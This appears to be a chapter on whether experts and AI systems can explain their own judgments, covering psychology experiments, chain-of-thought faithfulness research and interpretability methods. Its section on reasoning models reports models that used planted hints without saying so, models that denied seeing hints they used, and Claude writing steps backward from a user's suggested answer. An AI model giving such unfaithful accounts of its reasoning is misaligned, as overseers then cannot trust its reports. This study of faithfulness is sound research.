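The claim that radiologists can detect an abnormality without knowing where it is has also been seriously challenged. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) showed 12 experienced mammogram readers images with either no abnormality or a single lump, each for a quarter of a second or a full second. The table shows how often the readers clicked exactly on the lump after correctly reporting one.

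| Images | After a quarter of a second | After one second |
|---|---|---|
| Low-density breasts, where lumps are easier to see | 35% | 55% |
| High-density breasts, where lumps are harder to see | 11% | 24% |
| Random clicks | 4% | 4% |

Many of the other clicks landed close to the lump, which suggests that the readers knew roughly where it was. Guessing can also look like detecting a lump without locating it. Suppose a reader looks at 20 images that each contain a lump, sees it in 8, and guesses "lump" in a quarter of the other 12. She will be right about 3 more images without knowing where to click. In the high-density images, Carrigan and colleagues found no more cases of this kind than guessing would produce.

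The two studies used different images. Evans and colleagues included distortions of the breast tissue, which have no clear edge to click on, so their radiologists had a harder task. Carrigan and colleagues' results do not explain how radiologists could learn anything from a breast with no lump in it. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* suggests there are probably two kinds of first impression, one that guides the eye to a spot and another that comes from the texture of the whole breast.

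Later work supports the second kind. According to *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, radiologists respond to something in images taken before a cancer is visible. Looking for longer does not seem to help them identify it. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, compared half a second of viewing with unlimited viewing and found no consistent difference in performance, although the signal was weak in both cases. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, tested 34 radiologists on filtered images. Removing some of the coarser detail improved their performance on mammograms of women who developed cancer two or three years later.

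Researchers are beginning to describe what the radiologists respond to. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* reports that measurements of a whole image can predict how abnormal it will look to them. These measurements may be useful in a computer program, but a radiologist cannot use them to explain her judgment to a colleague. The method that worked for Carlson would also fail, because the radiologist has no spot to circle, whereas the senior doctor could show her trainee the skin between the girl's ribs.

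### Recording experts' reasoning for language models

Companies that train language models want examples of how experts reason as well as their answers, which has revived the old problem in expert systems of getting experts to put their reasoning into words. A model can learn from ordinary prose, so an expert can now talk a problem through instead of having to state if-then rules.

Zou and Xu (2026) argue in *BC Protocol* that experts leave too much out when they write alone and should talk to a questioner instead. The questioner needs to know enough to follow the expert, but not so much that both take the same things for granted. The questioner probes most deeply by changing one of the expert's unstated assumptions and asking whether the conclusion would still hold.

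In a test on judgments about fiction, Zou questioned Xu, who acted as the expert. The test compared 20 pieces of reasoning from their conversations with 20 that Xu wrote alone on the same topics. Three language models scored all 40 from 1 to 5 without being told which came from the conversations.

| What the models scored | Conversation | Writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Natural reasoning, with hesitation and self-correction | 4.80 | 1.30 |
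| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Hidden assumptions made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Information for the length | 3.02 | 4.07 |

People hesitate and correct themselves in any conversation and usually edit this out of their writing, which could explain the difference in the first row, the one Zou and Xu emphasise. The difference in completeness was small enough to be chance. The third row is the most relevant to whether questioning brings out what experts leave unsaid, and it shows no benefit. Zou and Xu suggest that the models may have credited Xu with explaining a technical term when he had only used it, or that Xu is unusually explicit when writing alone. Either could be true, but the experiment still has not shown that the method works.

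Yuan's (2026) *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* is purely theoretical. It sets out a framework in which experts' judgments come from tensions between their commitments, such as tradition and innovation. Zou and Xu went further by measuring something, but their scores describe the text, and they left whether the text improves a model to a separate paper.

Biederman and Shiffrar's experiment suggests a way to test this. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the conversations and another on the same expert's solo writing, leave a third untrained, and test all three on new cases. This would work best in a field where someone can check the answers, such as recognising infections in babies. With fiction, the test could show only whether the model's judgments had come to match Xu's.

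## Whether stated reasons are the real ones, in people and in language models

An expert who explains a judgment in full, to a student or for a company's training data, may still be wrong about how she made it. Psychologists have tested for this kind of mistake by influencing people's choices and then asking them why they chose as they did. Researchers now run very similar tests on language models.

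### The stockings on the right

Polanyi said that we can know more than we can tell. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people also confidently explain choices whose causes they cannot observe.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance.

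Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers are used to looking at everything before they choose, which favours whatever they see last. If so, a shopper who praised the knit may have been right that the last pair felt finest to her. But she didn't know why it felt finest, and if someone had moved that pair to the left, she might well have praised another pair's knit.

In a second experiment, students watched a filmed interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm and enthusiastic, and the rest saw one in which he was cold and intolerant. Most who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said these features had made them like him less. But his accent was essentially the same in both films, so it irritated them mainly because they disliked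 him.

### What an outsider would have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make it. They often get the answer right, but a stranger could get it right in the same way.

To test this, Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read a job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how such details would influence someone. The table shows the correlations.

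| Quality rated | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Each correlation is based on only five pairs of numbers, so the low ones are very imprecise. The close match between readers and outsiders on all four qualities is better evidence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

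They admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some subjects may have been right to name another cause as more important. In one experiment, people who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, the share giving the target answer rose from 10% to 20%, so about half of the people who gave it would have done so anyway. Someone who said "My mother uses Tide" may therefore have been giving the real reason.

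Nisbett and Wilson also predicted that people would most often miss influences such as tone of voice and posture, for which we have few words, and things that fail to happen. Doctors rely on both kinds of clue. The senior doctor's best clue to the exhaustion of the girl with asthma was that she did not reach for a toy.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stockings experiment shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which of them it influenced. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving a reason that could not be the real one.

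Researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand each person the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26% counting the cases where they said afterwards that they had noticed something.

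Most people gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some mentioned a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as the woman's smile when the face in the photograph they now held was solemn. Raters who did not know when the photographs had been swapped found the explanations given after a swap as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest.

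The research group's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) reports the same effect with men's faces and abstract patterns. It suggests that invented reasons may be normal, and that anyone who thinks a reason is truthful should have to argue that it is. This goes further than the evidence, because people may explain a choice by looking at the photograph in their hand and describing what they find attractive about it. They would then give similar explanations with and without a swap. When there was no swap, this would also often be a good way to recover the real reason.

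People may also have noticed more than they said. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out people merely being afraid to speak up. But in a later experiment, people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence from pupil responses and behaviour that people detect swaps without reporting them. If so, people retain more information about their choice than their words suggest, which makes their explanations look like a worse guide to what they know.

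### The weights experts say they use

Experts might explain their judgments better than shoppers do, since experts make the same kind of judgment many times. Researchers can check this by asking an expert how much weight she gives each cue and comparing her answer with the weights in a formula fitted to her decisions.

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed these comparisons in 1971. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from questionnaire scores, or stockbrokers assessing shares. Every study that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies between the stated weights and the fitted ones. But Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that almost all of these studies also found some agreement, which was more than the pair had found nearly anywhere else.

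They thought the agreement came from training. A psychologist learns from her teachers that a high score on the schizophrenia scale indicates severe illness, so she could state roughly the right weight before seeing any patients. To find out whether she knows anything about her own judgments, a researcher could also ask her what weights a colleague uses. If that answer predicts her own decisions as well as her answer about herself does, she is probably repeating what she was taught.

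The discrepancies are also hard to interpret, because the formula's weights may differ from the ones the psychologist really uses, especially when two questionnaire scores nearly always rise and fall together.

### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people can report their thoughts accurately if researchers ask for the right thing at the right time. They argued that whatever a person is attending to stays briefly in short-term memory, where the person can put it into words. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 while thinking aloud might say "315", the result of 7 times 45, and then "765". If a researcher asks only at the end of a long session how the person did the sums, the person may have forgotten and have to work out what they probably did.

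In many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, experimenters asked subjects for information that the subjects had never had in memory. In one, an experimenter told subjects that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why. Each subject had been in only one group, so none could remember what made that group different. Ericsson and Simon also distinguished thinking aloud from explaining. Saying what is already on your mind may slow you down slightly, but having to explain it makes you attend to other things and can change what you do.

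Their evidence includes studies in which people reported their own decision rules very well. In one, people sorting cards stated a rule before placing each card, and they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, people described afterwards how they had been choosing between alternatives, and their descriptions fitted more than 90% of their choices. But people had deliberately tried out these rules, so we can infer little from these results about judgments made at a glance.

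In a 1931 puzzle by the psychologist Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the puzzle within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third of them mentioned his hint. Nisbett and Wilson doubted even those reports, because people who had also seen a useless hint credited that one instead. Ericsson and Simon noted that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps mentioned the hint, and that those who didn't mention it said the solution came all at once.

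Ericsson and Simon therefore agree with their opponents that people cannot observe how they make the judgments that are hardest to explain. They think recognising something can take as little as a twentieth of a second and leaves no intermediate steps in short-term memory, and that long practice removes the steps from other skills. On either view, the doctor cannot observe how she recognised at the door that a patient was seriously ill, just as Margolis's pitcher cannot see how the catcher chose a signal. But if she then works through the possible diagnoses aloud, her words may be a good record of that part of her thinking.

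### What a model writes before it answers

A language model can also write out steps before it answers. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and reasoning models are trained to produce them at length. The model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. The written steps can therefore help produce the answer, much as writing down an intermediate result helps a person multiply.

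A language model does a great deal of calculation before it produces each word, and it may reach an answer without using the reasoning steps it writes. One way to check is to alter those steps. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the written steps short, inserted mistakes or reworded them. If a model gives the same answer after someone puts a serious mistake in its working, it probably did not rely on that part.

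Researchers can also plant a hint. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a remark that favours one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the remark.

A recent result suggests that the outcome is partly settled before the model writes anything. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a hint. Using only activity from before the first word of reasoning, the classifiers predicted this as well as a language model that had read the whole chain of reasoning. This does not prove that the answer was already fixed, since an early tendency could still change. The classifiers could also match the language model easily if the chains seldom mentioned the hints, and Chen and colleagues (2025) had found that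 reasoning models rarely say they used a hint that influenced them.

A model's explanation is sometimes false rather than incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question but used one to answer it. The shoppers also denied that position had mattered, but they could not observe its effect, whereas the hint was in the text the models were processing.

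More encouragingly, *Lie to Me* cites a test in which three reasoning models mentioned hints substantially more often than ordinary models did, although the test used only one kind of hint, an appeal to the user's opinion. It also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a harmful hint conflicts with the rest of the working, so the model has to deal with it in the text, while a helpful one fits in unnoticed. A reader who saw only the figure for harmful hints would greatly overestimate how much the model disclosed in general.

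These percentages also depend on how many answers the hint changed. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 300 questions and mentions the hint in 60 of them, a rate of 20%. If it would have switched on 60 of the 300 anyway, because its answers vary from one run to the next, the hint changed only 240, and the rate could be as high as 25%. Nisbett and Wilson made the same correction in their word-pair experiment. They found that nobody who had been influenced said so for some words, while for others more than twice as many people reported an influence as the word pair had probably affected.

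### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic have compared some of a model's explanations directly with what happened inside it. In 2025 they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59. One group of internal features produced a rough total of about 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and the two results together gave 95.

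When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The researchers think the model's explanations imitate those that people wrote in its training data, while its method of adding developed separately because it produced correct answers. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people take many of their explanations from the surrounding culture.

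The same researchers also traced the steps a model wrote before its answer. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it used the square root of 64, as it wrote. In another problem, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model divided 4 by 5 internally, then wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model wrote steps that led to the new one.

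In a medical example, the model's stated reason was at least partly the real one. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested vision problems and explained that she might have pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features representing pre-eclampsia were active before the word appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

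These examples show that a model's explanations can be true or false, but not how often each happens. The researchers chose cases that their method could trace, and the method captures only part of the model's calculation. In the cosine problem, they also had a good idea of what they would find.

### Can models report what happens inside them?

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) tests whether models can report their own internal states by altering a model's internal activity and asking it about the change. A report counts only if it is accurate and depends on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The study scored only the first piece of text in each reply, so the model could not work out the answer from odd things it had already written. The alterations changed the reports, and the paper argues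 that the models process information about their own states before answering.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They re-examined an experiment in which a model sorted sentences according to its internal response to them. A simple classifier given only the words of the sentences did as well as the model, so the model could have done the task without consulting its internal state. When they changed the task so that the categories no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common category.

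They also looked at an experiment by Lindsey (2025), in which Claude models could sometimes tell that someone had inserted a concept into their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched its internal activity. Four other models often reported tampering there too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual without knowing where it came from. (Claude's internal activity is not open to outside researchers, so this may not apply to the models Lindsey tested.)

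Singh and colleagues ask whether a model represents its own states as its own, which is a higher standard than a faithful explanation needs. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too high, and be right every time, without any self-awareness. But the message would still correctly report the alteration and be caused by it. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires only this kind of causal connection. That could be enough for a hospital that wants to know why a model sent a patient to intensive care. However, a model that cannot tell an altered internal state from an unusual prompt fails even this lower standard, because it names the wrong cause.

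### Models that could report their own weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that models can report the basis of their decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, they gave two OpenAI models a set of preferences and then asked the models about them.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom made a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. Each choice depended on five features, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave every feature a random weight between −100 and 100. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models were using, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they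 weighed each feature.

| Correlation between reported weights and the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the training on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the characters' choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The models were not shown any choices when they reported the weights, and they could not have used common sense to work out what Macbeth wanted. The further training also improved their reports about preferences that the researchers had not given them.

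If the features vary independently and the model always follows the weights it actually gives them, these correlations imply that someone who knew only the weights GPT-4o reported could predict about two-thirds of its choices before the further training and about three-quarters afterwards, compared with half by guessing.

Singh and colleagues note that the models may have drawn on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them. While learning to choose large flats for Macbeth, a model might also have learned that Macbeth likes large flats. A report based on that knowledge would still be useful, but it would leave out anything unusual that affected a particular choice, such as a remark by the user.

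### Comparing people and models

Several of these experiments ask the same thing of people and of models.

| Test | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Plant an influence and see whether the explanation mentions it | No shopper mentioned the position of the stockings | According to Chen and colleagues, reasoning models rarely mention a hint they used |
| Compare stated weights with those shown by decisions | Psychologists and stockbrokers showed some agreement but serious discrepancies | Plunkett and colleagues found correlations of about 0.5, or 0.75 after training |
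| See whether an outsider's report is as good | Outsiders matched the women who read the job application | Original models did much worse than trained ones in Plunkett and colleagues; simple classifiers did as well as the model in Singh and colleagues |

The first two rows suggest that both people and models report a stable policy better than a passing influence. A psychologist can say that she takes the schizophrenia scale seriously, and GPT-4o can report that Macbeth wants high ceilings. These abilities would not help a shopper notice that she favours whatever is on the right, or help a model mention a hint that influenced its answer.

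The models passed a stricter test than the experts did, because nobody could guess the models' random weights, whereas an outsider could guess a psychologist's weights from a textbook. This does not show that models can report their own weights more accurately than people can, because nobody had given the psychologists random weights. A fair comparison would train people on Macbeth's choices, without telling them his weights, until they chose as he would, and then ask them what the weights were. Plunkett and colleagues mention recent work by Morris and others in which people sometimes explained their decisions accurately.

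### A sound reason and a faithful one

A judgment can be justified even if the stated reason did not produce it, though some people conclude otherwise from this evidence. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 is an example. Claude described the schoolbook method, which proves that the answer is 95 and which anyone who can add can check. It had actually used a different method, which was also sensible. The answer was therefore well supported and the stated reason was sound, but the explanation was not faithful, because it did not describe how Claude got the answer.

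A faithful explanation can also be a bad argument. If the model had written "I put 0.8 because you said the answer was 4", it would have named the real cause but given no reason to believe that the cosine was 0.8. A calculator gives about 0.76 if the angle is in radians. The reader can find this mistake by checking the step, without knowing where the number came from.

Checking the steps is enough when they form a proof, but a case for a diagnosis can be one-sided even if every statement in it is true, as when the doctor mentioned only the cues she found. If a user suggested the diagnosis to the model, they could start a new conversation, suggest a different diagnosis and see whether the model argues for it just as readily. If it does, the fact that the model produced a plausible case is only weak evidence for the diagnosis, and the user should look at all the evidence about the patient.

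Faithfulness matters more when someone wants to predict what the judge will do next. Suppose a model's users always suggest an answer, their suggestions are right 90% of the time, and the model always adopts them, so it is also right 90% of the time. Suppose also that it writes a sound argument whenever the suggestion is correct, but could have solved only 40% of the problems by itself. For a new user who makes no suggestion, the model will be right only 40% of the time, and it will repeat any wrong answer a user suggests.

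A faithful explanation would reveal that the model had followed the suggestion, which the new user could not tell from the model's record or its correct arguments. It would also help show which past cases to count, the same problem as when the doctor with a good record on adults had to judge a child with a rash. Someone checking the model would then know to keep separate records for questions with and without a suggestion.

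A person who gives a reason that wasn't the real basis for their judgment can decide to follow it from then on, but a language model's explanation does not normally affect its answers in later conversations, because writing it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It can affect them only if someone includes it in those conversations or trains the model on it.

Nisbett and Wilson tested whether readers' stated reasons were their real ones by cutting details from a scene in John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Of the students whose version described the baby's messy crib, 86% said the description made the scene more powerful. But students whose version left out the description found the scene just as powerful.

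Even that experiment had to compare different groups, because people who have already read a scene can't read a changed version as if it were new to them. Nor can a doctor who has seen a patient with grey skin judge the same patient afresh without it. With a language model, researchers can remove one detail, ask the question again in a new conversation and repeat this hundreds of times. They can therefore test a model's stated reason for a single decision much more thoroughly than a doctor's.

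## How far a learned system's decisions can be explained

Removing a detail and asking for the judgment again can test a reason that someone has already proposed. But a network that grades eye photographs or plays chess outputs only a grade or a move, so anyone who wants the reasons for its decisions has to work them out.

### Why there is no list to read

An expert system such as MYCIN stores its rules separately, so a programmer can look up which ones it applied. A neural network has only weights, and training adjusts them all a little at a time until the network's answers are mostly right. Nothing in this process makes any one weight stand for something people have a word for. As Budding explains, what a network learns is usually spread over many weights, which do not correspond one-to-one to rules. A person could follow every multiplication in a network that sorts cats from dogs without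 finding a rule about pupils or ears.

The reason for a decision can still be simple enough to state in a few words once researchers have found it. Budding describes a network that correctly labelled photographs of horses because all the horse pictures in its training set carried a watermark. It also did well in testing, since the test pictures came from the same collection.

The main methods for finding such reasons give the user different things.

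| Method | What it outputs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the input | How much each region or feature contributed to an answer | What it was about the region that mattered, and how the features combine |
| Fitting a stand-in model | A short rule that imitates the network | Whatever the network does differently from the rule |
| Building a readable model | The rule that makes the decisions | Patterns too complicated for a short rule |
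| Comparing with stored examples | The past cases most like this one | In what respect they are alike |
| Tracing internal features | Some of the steps between input and answer | Steps that the method misses or that nobody can name |

### Scoring the input

For an image, the scores usually form a heat map, which colours the regions that contributed most to the answer. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, a 2026 review, recommends heat maps for checking that a network responds to plausible structures, such as blood vessels, rather than flaws in the image. A heat map highlighting the watermark would have revealed that the horse network relied on it.

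Heat maps are less useful when the region is plausible and nobody knows what to look for in it. Networks can tell a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph, which eye doctors cannot. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* that heat maps in earlier work highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of images and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps did not show whether the disc's size, colour or edge mattered. The chick sexer's circle was enough for Biederman and Shiffrar because they could see the difference once they knew where to look, but ophthalmologists had looked at optic discs throughout their careers without seeing this difference.

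When the input is a list of features, a popular method called SHAP gives each feature a score, using a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and a feature's score is the average change in the output when it is added.

Suppose one network sends a patient to intensive care only if he has both grey skin and fast breathing, while another does so if he has either sign. To score the signs for a patient who has both, we start with neither, add them one at a time, and average each sign's effect on the decision over the two possible orders. The decision changes when the second sign is added if the network requires both, and when the first is added if it requires only one. Each sign comes first in one order and second in the other, so both signs score ½ in both networks. A doctor who saw only the scores could not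 tell the two networks apart, although they would treat a patient with grey skin and normal breathing differently.

According to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026), most explanations of medical AI in current use come from methods applied after training, such as heat maps and SHAP.

### A stand-in that agrees 99 times out of 100

Researchers can also fit a simpler model to a network's answers, as Hoffman did with clinicians. This model may cover all of the network's decisions or only one. LIME, a widely used method for single decisions, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the network's answer to each, and fits a simple formula to the results.

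Suppose a network decides which children with asthma need a doctor urgently, based only on whether the skin between the ribs pulls in at each breath. The hospital, which does not know this, fits a simpler model to the network's answers for 100 children and gets the rule "urgent if wheezing".

| Children | Number | Network | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheezing, skin pulling in | 40 | Urgent | Urgent |
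| Quiet, breathing easily | 59 | Not urgent | Not urgent |
| Quiet, skin pulling in | 1 | Urgent | Not urgent |

The rule and the network disagree only about a girl who has stopped wheezing because she is exhausted. The network flags her, but a doctor who has learned the rule may dismiss the alert as a malfunction because she isn't wheezing.

The rule also gives the right answer for each of the 40 wheezing children but the wrong reason, because the network was not responding to their wheezing. The hospital could check another hundred ordinary cases without discovering this. It would find out much faster by testing a child who wheezes but breathes easily, whom the network would classify as "not urgent" and the stand-in as "urgent". A stand-in fitted only to altered copies of the girl's case would do better, because changing her rib movement would change the network's answer and adding a wheeze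 would not.

### Models that people can read

The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that hospitals and courts should not explain a network's important decisions with a stand-in, a simpler model that imitates the network. A stand-in that matched the network on every case could replace it. Any other stand-in is wrong about some cases, and the people affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. She proposed building models simple enough to read instead.

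Rudin and her colleagues built a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula. They faithfully explain every prediction the model makes, but a defendant may still object that being a young man is a bad reason to keep someone in jail.

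Rudin thinks simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones when the data come in meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. Photographs are harder, because the colour of a single pixel means almost nothing. One compromise is a network that scores small patches of a photograph separately and combines the scores into a decision. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) tested such a network on photographs of eyes, some of which had damage from diabetes. Six ophthalmologists graded images first without the network, then with its decision and confidence, and finally with boxes around up to twelve patches that had contributed most to the decision.

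The study reports that the network made screening faster and more accurate. Measuring how much the boxes helped requires comparing the third condition with the second, because a correct verdict would help even without an explanation. There were also only six readers, three of whom had co-written the study. The boxes show which patches counted towards the verdict, but a network still scores each patch, so a doctor has to work out what looked diseased. Some boxes contain healthy tissue, because the network also draws them on healthy eyes it has wrongly classed as diseased.

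### Likeness to stored cases

A system can also justify an answer by showing the past cases that most resemble the new one. This comes closest to how chick sexers describe matching a bird to a type, and it gives a doctor cases she can examine. But the likeness she sees may not be the one the system used. If a network matches two X-rays because they came from the same scanner, she might notice that both have a shadow on the left lung and conclude that the match is sound.

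*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a face-recognition system sold by the employer of two of the paper's authors. One part of the system turns each face into a string of numbers that nobody can interpret. Another part divides the string into blocks, compares them with stored faces and chooses a match by majority vote. The share of blocks that agree serves as a measure of confidence. A user learns whose face matched and how strongly, but not whether the nose or the hairline was responsible. Polanyi's witness, who recognises a face but cannot describe it, is in much the same position but has no vote count to measure confidence by.

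### Looking for human concepts inside a network

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explaining a single answer from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. Anthropic did some of both when it traced how Claude added 36 and 59. Such work can show that an internal feature affects the answer, but someone has to recognise what the feature stands for, which is easiest when people already have a word for it.

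Chess is a good test of how much of a learned system's play existing words can describe. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many strong correspondences between its internal activity and the concepts human players use.

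A network processes a position in a series of layers, and more recent work suggests that these correspondences weaken in the deeper layers, where they would be most informative. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Guessing would score 50% for a concept present in half of all positions. The deeper layers may use ideas that chess players have no words for, or they may hold familiar concepts in a form the test could not detect.

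### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that people did not already have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. Then they searched for a pattern of internal activity that involved as few of the network's units as possible and was stronger throughout the chosen line than in the rejected ones. They called each such pattern a concept.

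The researchers tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that did not know the concept, trained it on positions that exemplified the concept, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They also dropped any concept they could reconstruct as well from the patterns in human games as from those in AlphaZero's, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

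The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each tried a set of puzzles, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new ones based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
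|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, the natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White can then come out ahead by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally consider a bad trade. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

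The grandmasters' scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call the average gain statistically significant. A cruder check, which counts only rises and falls, is less decisive. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general, though Schut and colleagues point out that players of this standard already look for them.

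The researchers tried to describe one of the concepts in words, as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but warned that this description might be incomplete and conceded that it is not obvious what the puzzles based on the concept have in common. The grandmaster who studied it still went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. If the improvement is real, the grandmaster learned from examples what the teacher could not list, as the trainee did with the two quiet children.

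### Teaching people to tell a man's retina from a woman's

Delavari and colleagues trained a network on about 3,300 photographs to tell men's retinas from women's. They looked at its heat maps and had a program alter photographs until the network classified them more strongly as male or as female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels and a more prominent optic disc. From these pictures, the researchers listed 14 specific guesses about how the sexes differ.

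They tested the guesses by measuring real photographs that the network had never been given. Nine held up in a first set of 100 photographs, and five of those held up again in a second set of 400. In men, the vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The guesses that men's discs were larger, brighter and sharper-edged failed in one set or the other.

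The second test was important because the first had exaggerated the differences. On average, men had 44 more branching points than women in the first set but only 17 more in the second, where the number varied by more than 50 from one person to the next. Someone who counted the branching points perfectly and always chose the photograph with more of them as the man's would be right only about 58% of the time.

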